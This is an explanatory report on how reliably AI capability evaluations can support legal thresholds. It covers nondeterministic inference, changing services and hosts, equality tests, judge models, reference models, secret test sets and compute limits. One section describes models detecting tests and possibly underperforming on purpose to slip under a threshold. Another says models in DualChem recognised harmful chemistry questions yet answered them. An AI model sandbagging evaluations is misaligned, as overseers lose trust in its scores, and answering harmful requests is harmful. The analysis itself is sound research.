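He's team sent one prompt to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's user forum. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* adds that all the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. The team then rewrote three operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

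Switching between two 16-bit number formats can also change a model's output on the same hardware, as Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. Servers store calculations from earlier prompts for reuse, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that reusing them can change an answer even when the server handles one request at a time.

Hardware and batch size can have a large effect on a model's scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size at temperature zero. For one reasoning model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, had a standard deviation across these combinations of up to 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit format and near zero in a 32-bit format.

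An evaluator can treat this variation as scatter between runs and average it out if the runs cover the conditions that vary. Ten runs on one idle server would use the same chips and nearly the same batch size, so they would show too little scatter.

### One name, a changing service

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou first reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in its March version to 2.4% in its June version. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the scores mostly reflected which guess each version favoured. After adding numbers that were not prime, Chen and colleagues reported a fall from 84% to 51%.

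The critics also objected to a coding test that failed the June version for putting formatting marks around its code, although a user could delete them. The study showed that the model's behaviour had changed in three months, but it was much weaker evidence that the model had become less capable, and a legal threshold would depend on capability.

A clearer case occurred in August and September 2025, when three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse, according to the company's *Model output quality* (2025). According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first fault, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change raised the share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. The second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. The third was a compiler error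 that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, and whether it did so could depend on the batch size.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to passages that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. The drop in the average score may also have been too small to notice. If misrouted requests succeeded 58% of the time instead of 78%, then with 16% of requests misrouted, the average would fall by 3.2 points, about the standard uncertainty of a 198-question test. The effect on a single task could be much larger, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so an agent might have spent a whole task there.

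The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests also varied by the platform where a laboratory bought its access. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) estimated how common changes are by checking 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Each check requested a single token and compared the service's reported probabilities with earlier ones. The study found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public. Two providers refused to give details, and one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The method is very sensitive, so some of the changes may not have noticeably affected any benchmark score.

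### The same weights on different hosts

Any company can run a model whose weights have been published, and each chooses its own software to do so. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models on a reference program and five widely used alternatives. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same, set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test from the institutes' first joint exercise, a small DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama. The two programs gave different answers to 27% of the questions.

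That was the largest gap. Over all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median difference between the best and worst program was 3.3 points. The DeepSeek model's GSM8K score was identical in all twelve runs on each program, so a laboratory using only Ollama would have had no sign that its result was 17 points below the reference. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards also varied, by 8.9 points, between programs.

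Pape and colleagues traced the gaps partly to default settings, which a tester can correct, and partly to small numerical differences. They also surveyed about 35,000 research papers and found that few reported the software. Published comparisons may therefore reflect differences between programs as well as between models. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) found that only 8 of 40 release reports for open-weight models included reruns of the competing models under one set-up.

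The Chinese company Moonshot AI found similar problems with its open-weight model Kimi K2 and began checking the companies that host it. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and looks at tool calls, the structured instructions by which a model runs a program or a search. It checks whether the hosted model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service, and whether the calls are in the correct format. Results for one version of the model in November 2025 included:

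| Host | Agreement on when to call a tool (F1) | Calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 72% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84% |

Moonshot set the pass mark for agreement by running its own service several times. Because the model's answers vary, these runs agreed with each other only 84% of the time on average and 82.7% at worst, so Moonshot accepted anything above 80%. This is a sensible way to set a tolerance when nobody knows the correct value. However, Moonshot competes with these hosts to sell access to Kimi K2, and it has published half of the test requests, so a host could tune its service to them. A regulator would want an independent body to run the checks on unpublished requests.

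Many of the faults were mundane. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of earlier anomalies to wrong settings for temperature and similar options. When a developer first ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular program for running models, the results differed greatly from those of the official service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* now advises users to choose copies of the model with an updated chat template, the file that puts a conversation into the form the model expects.

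### A test for whether two services run the same model

An outsider who can't inspect a host's computers can still compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. Collect about 10 answers per prompt from the trusted copy and 10 from the host, at temperature 1 so that the answers vary.
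3. For any two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token (or the same character, if the host returns only text).
4. Average these counts within the trusted copy's answers (S₁), within the host's answers (S₂) and between the two sets (S₁₂).
5. Calculate D = S₁ + S₂ − 2S₁₂.
6. Shuffle the answers to each prompt between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time. If the original D is larger than nearly all of the shuffled values, conclude that the services differ.

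Suppose the trusted copy's answers match one another in 30 positions on average, the host's match one another in 34, and answers from different sets match in 28. D is then 30 + 34 − 2 × 28 = 8. If both services ran the same model in the same way, the three averages would be equal apart from chance, and D would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test detected a median of 77.4% of alterations, which included watermarking and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits to save money). It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, accepting either precision as faithful. They set the false-alarm rate at 1% per service, so chance should have produced less than one false alarm across all 31. The test flagged 11 services. The paper discloses that co-author Percy Liang co-founded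 Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test.

A flagged service has a different distribution of answers but may be equally capable. On a coding benchmark, D explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on companies that resell access to models such as GPT-5, warns that a pass covers only the sampled prompts and does not certify faithful service. For a closed model, the only trusted copy available to an outsider is usually the developer's own service, which may itself be changing.

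### Changes around the model

A product built on a model can change while the model stays the same. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes the company made in 2026 reduced the quality of Claude Code, its programming agent. On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm from the word limit, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

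None of this affected the API that outside developers use. A laboratory testing Claude through it would therefore have noticed nothing, but one testing Claude Code could have got different scores in February, early April and May.

These changes made the product worse, but a regulator concerned about dangerous capabilities would worry more about changes that make a model more capable. A customer can connect the model to new tools, write a better prompt or train it further on specialised data, and a developer can loosen its safeguards. In the institutes' first joint exercise, prompting choices alone produced a 9.4-point gap between the UK and US reading scores. A model that passed at 65% could therefore exceed a 70% limit after release without any change to its weights.

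### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Developers have studied this by counting how often the model writes that it may be in a test, and by suppressing the internal activity associated with detecting a test to see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic used both methods in its 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and suppressing the associated activity made it misbehave more often in some scenarios.

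These results mainly concern how a model behaves, and they are weaker evidence about capability scores. A model might deliberately do worse when it detects a test, which could put its score on the wrong side of a capability threshold. Repeating the test would not reveal this, because the model could recognise it every time. A laboratory with the model's weights could try to suppress this recognition, but one with only online access could not.

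### Judge models that retire

The measuring instrument can change as well. Many tests use a commercial language model as the judge, and its developer may withdraw it. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) tried to reproduce MentalChat16K, a benchmark of how well models respond to people seeking mental health support. The original judges were no longer available, so they used GPT-4.1 in place of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of Gemini Pro.

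The new judges graded the same answers and gave lower scores on nearly every measure. Scores fell most for empathy, active listening and holistic understanding, while safety scores changed less. Replacing the judges probably caused the drop, because a judge that was still available gave nearly the same results as before on another benchmark. On a third benchmark, most scores changed by less than 0.05 even with newer judges. A regulator would probably have less trouble with a rubric under which judges check whether an answer contains a specific dangerous instruction than with one under which they give an overall impression.

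A laboratory could have the old and new judges grade the same answers before the old one is withdrawn, much as HbA1c laboratories compared two methods on the same blood. The comparison would give a single conversion formula only if the new judge were stricter by the same amount for every model, and the judge in the institutes' Japanese tests was not that consistent.

### What the remedies cost and miss

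The law determines what must stay the same between tests. If it concerns the maximum capability of a set of weights, faults at a hosting provider only add error to the measurement, and the laboratory should obtain the weights and run them well. If it concerns the service that customers use, the serving software, prompt, tools and safeguards are part of what is being measured.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it would miss |
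|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshots | Keeping old versions running | Server faults, new prompts and tools |
| Weight hashes | Very little | Changes outside the weights file |
| Signed version records | Staff time and disclosure of trade secrets | Faults that the developer has not noticed |
| Deterministic serving | Slower service | Systematic errors and deliberate changes |
| Retesting after defined changes | A full test each time | Changes missing from the list |
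| Continuous checks | From under a dollar per check | Changes that don't affect the sampled prompts |

A dated snapshot is a version of a model that the developer promises not to alter. Tests of it can be repeated only while the developer keeps it available. For *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to repeat 18 studies that had used OpenAI's models. They could run only five and fully reproduced none, though changes to the models are only one possible reason. A law could require developers to keep a tested snapshot available for as long as decisions based on the test can be appealed.

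A hash of the weights file would not reveal whether a host quantises the weights after loading them, and an outsider has to trust the host to report the hash of the file it uses. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for trust, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

A signed version record would list the hash together with the serving software, number format, prompt, tools and safeguards, and the signature would show whether anyone had altered the entry. Such a record could have helped Anthropic in August 2025, when complaints rose after a routine load-balancing change and nobody immediately connected the two. It would not have revealed the compiler error, because Anthropic was running the software version it intended to run.

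Deterministic serving is useful when a developer disputes a result, because a court's expert could repeat the run and get the same transcript. In the Thinking Machines experiment, it increased the time for one job from 26 to 42 seconds. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that another team later cut the overhead to about 34%. The slowdown could be greater on a busy commercial service. In *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed determinism slowed the whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) found that one basic operation could run 36 times slower, and proposes a method with less overhead, based on how the server schedules requests. A government laboratory could accept such delays for its own tests more easily than a company could for all its customers.

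Determinism can also hide uncertainty. Even if a model's score varies by 9 points between hardware settings, a deterministic server will produce the same score every time. The laboratory should still measure the variation under different conditions and include it in the stated uncertainty.

Continuous checks are cheap because they only detect whether a model has changed and don't measure its capability. Gao and colleagues' test cost less than a dollar for each set of prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cut the cost of monitoring to a thirtieth of the alternatives' cost by using prompts whose answers change greatly when the model changes slightly, and tried the method on 131 services. A dishonest host could recognise the checking prompts and send them to a faithful copy of the original model, so a regulator would have to disguise them as ordinary traffic.

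Retesting is the only one of these remedies that gives a new score, but it takes a lot of time and computing. Moonshot's newer set of checks takes about 15 hours on 16 GPUs, and a test of dangerous hacking would probably take longer. Frequent changes multiply the work. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

Detecting a small change in a model's score takes many attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67% at the usual 5% significance level, a laboratory would need about 3,700 attempts on each version if it used different questions for the two versions. If it used the same questions for both, and the average variance within a question was 0.05, as in the earlier uncertainty budget, it would need about 900 attempts on each version.

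A rule could reserve the full test for changes that are likely to matter. New weights, further training, new tools, weaker safeguards or a larger token budget would always require the full test. Routine changes to software or prompts would require it only if a continuous check or a short test showed a shift in the model's results. The rule could be more lenient for models that scored far below the limit.

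The short test should compare each new version with the one the laboratory originally approved. If it compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a shift of 2 points, five updates could raise a model's score from 62% to 72% without triggering a retest. If AI services needed a new inspection after every software update, as breath analysers do, many would have to stop almost every week, or developers would delay repairs.

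## Frozen models and secret test sets as reference materials

Developers often change their online services, but anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it unchanged for years. A laboratory could use such a frozen model to check its methods, much as an inspector puts a standard weight on a shop scale. Secret test questions are instead part of the measuring instrument, and they stay secret so that developers cannot train models on them.

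### What a certified material must have

ISO 17034, which replaced ISO Guide 34, is the international standard for organisations that produce reference materials. *Towards defining reference materials for extracellular vesicle size, concentration, refractive index* (Welsh, van der Pol and colleagues, 2020) explains its requirements to researchers who measure tiny particles released by cells. The producer of a certified material must check that it is uniform and stable, determine its certified value by a valid procedure, and issue a certificate that states the value's uncertainty and traceability.

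The material should also be commutable, which means it behaves in the test as real samples do, unlike the processed blood in early HbA1c work. Commutability depends on the method. Plastic beads of known diameter can calibrate an instrument that measures the physical size of cell particles, but they can cause errors in one that infers size from scattered light, because plastic scatters more light than a cell particle of the same size.

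| Requirement | Frozen model | Secret test set |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | Copies of the weights are identical, but laboratories may run them differently | Batches of questions may differ in difficulty |
| Stability | The weights do not decay, but the software around them changes | The questions do not change, but they lose their value if they leak |
| Assigned value | A score on one named test, with its uncertainty | An estimated difficulty for each question |
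| Certificate | Hash, software, settings and score | How experts wrote the questions and who has seen them |
| Commutability | The model must react to test settings as new models do | No direct equivalent; construct validity is the closest |

### Checking a laboratory with a frozen model

Suppose several laboratories agree that a frozen model scores 64% on a hacking test, with a standard uncertainty of 1 point. Another laboratory runs the same model and gets 59%, also with a standard uncertainty of 1 point. The scores differ by 5 points, but compatible results would differ by less than 2.8, so this laboratory needs to find a fault before it tests anything new. With a reference score for Llama 3.1 405B, Singapore could have detected its answer-extraction fault in 2024 without seeing the other institutes' results.

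A frozen model is in some ways a better reference material than serum. A laboratory can confirm with a hash that its copy is exact, and copies never run out. A model frozen before anyone wrote the test questions cannot have memorised them, and it cannot look them up if it has no web access during the test.

A frozen model's assigned score is less convenient than a serum's assigned cholesterol level because it depends on the test as well as the model. The laboratories would have to agree on a new value whenever the tasks changed. The certificate would also have to name the software that runs the model, since the same weights can score differently on different programs.

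Commutability is the hardest requirement. Stronger models may need more tokens, so a laboratory with a low token limit could score the frozen model correctly but give the new one too low a score. Judge models cause a similar problem if they are more lenient with some models than with others. Epoch AI also reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make those models less typical. A laboratory could reduce these risks by using several frozen models from different developers, but it would still be assuming that the next model resembles them.

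No organisation appears to issue certified reference models. Two existing projects use models as references in looser ways.

### AILuminate's moving reference

*AILuminate* (2025) describes the first full version of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The benchmark measures how often a system gives unsafe responses, not what it can do. Most of its grades depend on a ratio:

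S* = system's percentage of unsafe responses ÷ reference system's percentage

A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, 0.1% unsafe responses.

The reference combines the two best-scoring systems that have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores. MLCommons expects this reference to improve over time. Suppose a system gives unsafe responses 1.2% of the time and the reference does so 1.0% of the time. The system's rate is 1.2 times the reference's, so it is rated "Good". If a later reference has a rate of 0.5%, the ratio rises to 2.4 and the same system is rated only "Fair". This is a reasonable way to tell buyers how a product compares with what is available, but a fixed legal threshold would need one named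 pair of reference systems that stayed the same until lawmakers changed it.

MLCommons regards errors by its evaluator, the group of AI models that classifies responses, as the largest source of uncertainty. It argues that the ratio substantially reduces their effect because the same evaluator also judges the reference. Whether it does depends on the kind of error. If the evaluator misses half of all unsafe responses from both systems, the ratio stays the same. But MLCommons designed its evaluator to miss few unsafe responses, accepting that it would flag many safe ones. Suppose the true rates are 2% for the system and 1% for the reference, and the evaluator catches every unsafe response but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. The measured rates are then 2.98% and 1.99%. The ratio falls from 2 to just under 1.5, and a system that should be graded "Fair" is graded "Good".

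### Models and tests on one scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) uses models to fix a scale. It relies on item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The formula resembles the mixed model in NIST's AI 800-3, but Epoch AI applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

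Suppose α is 1 for two tests, X and Y. An old model scores 73% on X, so its capability is 1 unit above X's difficulty. It scores 27% on Y, so its capability is 1 unit below Y's difficulty. These two scores link the tests by showing that Y is 2 units harder than X. A new model takes only Y and scores 73%, so its capability is 1 unit above Y's difficulty and 3 units above X's. It should therefore score about 95% on X.

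Each link adds uncertainty, as in a chain of calibrations. If each test has 200 independent questions, each of the three scores adds about 0.16 units of uncertainty, for a combined 0.28. The 95% range for the new model's score on X is then about 92% to 97%.

The slope determines how well a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI gives two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model's index has to rise by about 35 points to lift its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but by only about 13 points on ARC-AGI.

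The formula depends only on differences between capability (C) and difficulty (D), so adding 100 to every C and D would not change any expected score. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two values have no uncertainty because they are definitions. Every other model's uncertainty range describes its position relative to them.

Scientists once fixed the Celsius scale in a similar way, with freezing and boiling water, but anyone could boil water to check a thermometer. The weights of both anchor models are private, so if the developers withdraw the models, nobody can run them on a new benchmark. Anthropic also used the name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" for two versions, released in June and October 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, estimated that the two differed by about a fifth of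 the distance from the June version to GPT-5. A certificate for an anchor would therefore have to identify the exact version.

A comment thread on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep the two anchors, but Epoch AI says it may revisit them. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index when new data arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even if its own scores have not changed. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported values of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. A legal limit between those two values could have applied to different models after the next recalculation. A regulator could avoid this by freezing the data and parameters used for legal decisions, but known errors would then stay in place for longer.

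### How much one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues summarize a model's capabilities with a single number for simplicity, though they acknowledge that it can't capture them fully. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this number explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. But it predicted scores that were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a programming benchmark and too high for several Claude models on a benchmark that involves images.

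*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) adds human test-takers, which makes the problem more obvious. Most people do nearly perfectly on some visual puzzles and little better than chance on difficult science questions, while many models do the opposite, so one scale can't order the two tests by difficulty correctly for both groups. The study replaced the single capability with four, which predicted left-out scores much better. However, it had data for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and needed extra assumptions to reach a stable answer.

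Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low general score despite being very capable in its field. A legal limit based on the general index could therefore miss a model trained mainly for hacking. Epoch AI publishes a separate cybersecurity index, which would better suit a law aimed at hacking ability.

An independent dataset gives some support to the general ranking. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler form of item response theory to its own collection of results for 74 models and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's index. If both sets of values follow bell curves, that correlation means the two rankings disagree about roughly one pair of models in six. This is good agreement for research on trends, but would leave many disputes about models near a legal limit.

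### Old models and new tests

An old, weak model is a poor calibrator for a test that only much stronger models can pass. Suppose a new benchmark has a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, should score about 1.8%, or between three and four questions out of 200. A model at 120 should get one or two. With so few correct answers, chance could easily hide the 10-point index gap between the two models.

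Testing the old model would not even show whether the laboratory's software worked. If a fault made the software reject every right answer, the model would score 0%. That is within two standard uncertainties of the expected 1.8%, so the laboratory would still pass its check.

Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guesses. A new benchmark's difficulty is also hard to estimate when few models score in that range. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models do well on them. If so, a model that later does well on one of these benchmarks will seem more capable than it is.

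Laboratories could add easier tasks that the old model solves about half the time. These would reveal a fault in software that all the tasks share, but not a token limit that is too low only for the hard ones. For the hard tasks, they would need a newer reference model, and they would have to run both models on the same intermediate tests before retiring the old one. If each handover added an independent uncertainty of 2 index points, nine handovers would together add 6. Skipping a handover is worse. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, eight older question-answering benchmarks were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so nobody knows how current models would compare on them.

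### Why evaluators keep questions secret

GSM1k was an early check on whether public questions inflate scores. The school mathematics questions in GSM8K had been public since 2021. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, had people write roughly 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty for GSM1k. Some families of models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little difference. The public questions had therefore inflated some models' scores more than others, so a regulator could not correct for the effect by subtracting the same amount from every score.

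A frozen model can make comparisons between public and secret test scores more reliable. Suppose a new model scores 80% on 500 public questions and 70% on 500 secret ones. The standard uncertainty of the difference is 2.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the secret questions might be harder. If a model frozen before either set was published scores about the same on both, leakage becomes the more likely cause.

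Secrecy also depends on who has access. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems learned only then about the funding and about OpenAI's access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI was holding back a smaller set, but outsiders could not check the agreement. The dispute damaged trust in the score even without evidence that OpenAI had broken its promise.

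### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 24 July 2026 to serve as a neutral host. Data providers submit an unreleased dataset and a task, and model providers submit models. Neither has to show its data or models to the other. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both the datasets and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. Participation is voluntary.

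The first three tasks ask models to analyse images related to quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and video events. According to NIST's road map (2026), the programme began with results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields, but has set no dates because the pace depends on capacity and interest. For each result, NIST will publish the dataset, task, metric, score and measures of uncertainty.

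This arrangement addresses several difficulties with testing models online, because developers don't receive the questions and NIST knows which model it has tested. NIST could also keep one submitted model as a reference and rerun it whenever the test software changed. But the tasks are unrelated to dangerous capabilities, and NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. A developer worried about theft may also refuse to hand over its strongest model.

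### DualChem

DualChem is closer to the concerns behind a capability threshold, because its 600 questions cover chemistry that could serve either legitimate research or harm. Scale AI released results from the benchmark on 28 October 2026, under a research agreement with CAISSI. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that chemists wrote the questions, evaluators with doctorates reviewed them, and CAISSI and other government experts influenced the scope.

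Scale tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50% accuracy. The best reached about 67%, with a standard uncertainty of 1.9 points by the simple formula for independent questions. The benchmark can still measure stronger models, though perhaps not for long, since Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Scale also ran a small version of the outcome research that a threshold would need. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on their own and about 48% with a language model's help. This 16-point gain is more relevant to risk than a model's score alone. Still, the participants were only answering questions, and doing the chemistry in a laboratory would be harder. Models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway, so a regulator could not treat this recognition as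 a safeguard.

In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell of Scale said the questions are held out because models overfit to widely distributed tests. But Scale has its own interests. It does business with AI developers, and Meta, which makes its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. Fenkell said the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions. For a legal test, a public laboratory would also need to control the questions and run the models.

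### Leaks through ordinary use

Even an honest holder of a secret test set leaks information by using it. A laboratory can forbid a developer from keeping the questions sent to the developer's online service, but it can't easily check whether the developer has complied.

Scores also leak information. Suppose the legal limit is 70% and a developer submits 20 slightly different versions of a model, each with a true score of 72%. If the scores have independent errors with a standard uncertainty of 2 points, the lowest score will average 68.3%. The developer could then release that version as if it were under the limit. NIST's face recognition tests restrict how often developers may submit software, and a regulator could do the same. The regulator could also retest the version chosen for release on questions it had kept unused.

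Another remedy is for the laboratory to draw a new random sample of questions from a large pool for each test. If it drew 200 questions from a pool of 2,000 each time, a developer whose models took ten tests would have received about 65% of the pool. The laboratory would therefore have to keep adding questions and retiring old ones.

Schools have long replaced exam questions. *Educational Measurement* (2026) lists designs in which two groups of students take different tests that share some anchor questions, or in which examiners try out new questions alongside ones of known difficulty. These methods need enough shared questions and test-takers. The tutorial *IRT Equating using mirt* warns that 10 anchor questions and 500 simulated students can give a rather noisy link between tests. AI evaluators can use more questions, but ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI's index covered only 198 models.

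Leaked anchor questions would also bias the link. New models would score higher on them than their ability warrants, which would make the replacement questions look harder than they are. Later models that solved the replacements would then get too much credit. Frozen models that predate the leak could help detect the bias, as long as they are strong enough to solve some of the questions.

### The cost of replacing questions

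A secret question stops being useful once every strong model can answer it. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory to biology tests and found that many tasks were no longer informative. Models' recent gains were mostly on the difficult tasks, which researchers think are more relevant to real risks. A regulator could drop the easy tasks from the score, but would then need a steady supply of hard ones.

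Esposito and Zhang (2026) formally model the economics of writing benchmark questions in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. A question is most useful when its difficulty is close to the capability of the best AI models and developers have not seen it or trained for it. As AI models improve, fewer experts can write such questions, so each replacement costs more. Private benchmark makers spend too little on writing them because they capture only part of the questions' value to society. Esposito and Zhang assume the rising cost instead of deriving it, and their evidence on expert labour comes from one platform, micro1. Their case for public funding is still plausible, since a question that only a few specialists can write will be expensive whoever pays for it.

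### Outside scrutiny and control of the questions

Keeping a test set secret also hides errors in its answer key. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97%, and outsiders who can't see the key won't know why. MLCommons keeps part of its evaluator's logic confidential for the same reason that others hide questions, to prevent developers from using it to get a perfect score, but this makes it harder for a developer to challenge a grade.

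Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current questions secret while publishing the procedures for writing, reviewing and scoring them, with independent bodies in charge. A regulator could also publish retired questions so outsiders could look for errors, but this would not reveal mistakes in the current set. In an appeal, the developer's expert could examine the current questions on the regulator's premises under a confidentiality order, though each additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

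The people who wrote a secret test set will remember their questions even after the set moves from a company to a public laboratory, and some of them may later work for AI developers. A laboratory could commission questions from many independent experts and let each see only a small share. A few people would still need access to the whole set to check for duplicates and uneven difficulty, and they should have no financial ties to the companies whose models they test.

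## Thresholds governments use now: training compute and case-by-case review

Governments have begun to set limits on AI without waiting for reference models or reliable secret tests. Some laws base the limit on the amount of computing used to train a model, which developers can already count. In other cases, officials or developers judge each model on the evidence.

### Three laws that count operations

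Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act then classifies the model as having systemic risk, and its provider (the company that puts it on the market) has extra duties.

| Law | Line (operations) | Main duties above the line |
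|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Publish a transparency report and report serious incidents; developers with revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents |

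All of these laws allow models above the threshold and only add duties for their developers, so a mistake harms a developer much less than a wrong reading harms a driver.

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so training compute is only a proxy for them. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Both the argument and the designation would probably depend on capability tests, whose results are uncertain.

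### Estimating the number of operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers choose their method of estimation. For a large language model of the usual design, one formula is

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens in training. The 6 arises because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust the parameters afterwards.

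Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model used in the government institutes' first joint exercise, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under California's.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second, and U is the share of that maximum it achieves. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for this model. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 40% utilisation, the result is about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The two estimates differ by 16%, and both fall on the same side of each threshold.

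The Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations, the true number could be 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. For any report between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true number could be on either side of the threshold. This tolerance is much looser than the 12% for a breath analyser in service at Germany's alcohol limit. It probably causes fewer disputes, because training runs differ from one another by factors of ten or more and few fall so close to the threshold.

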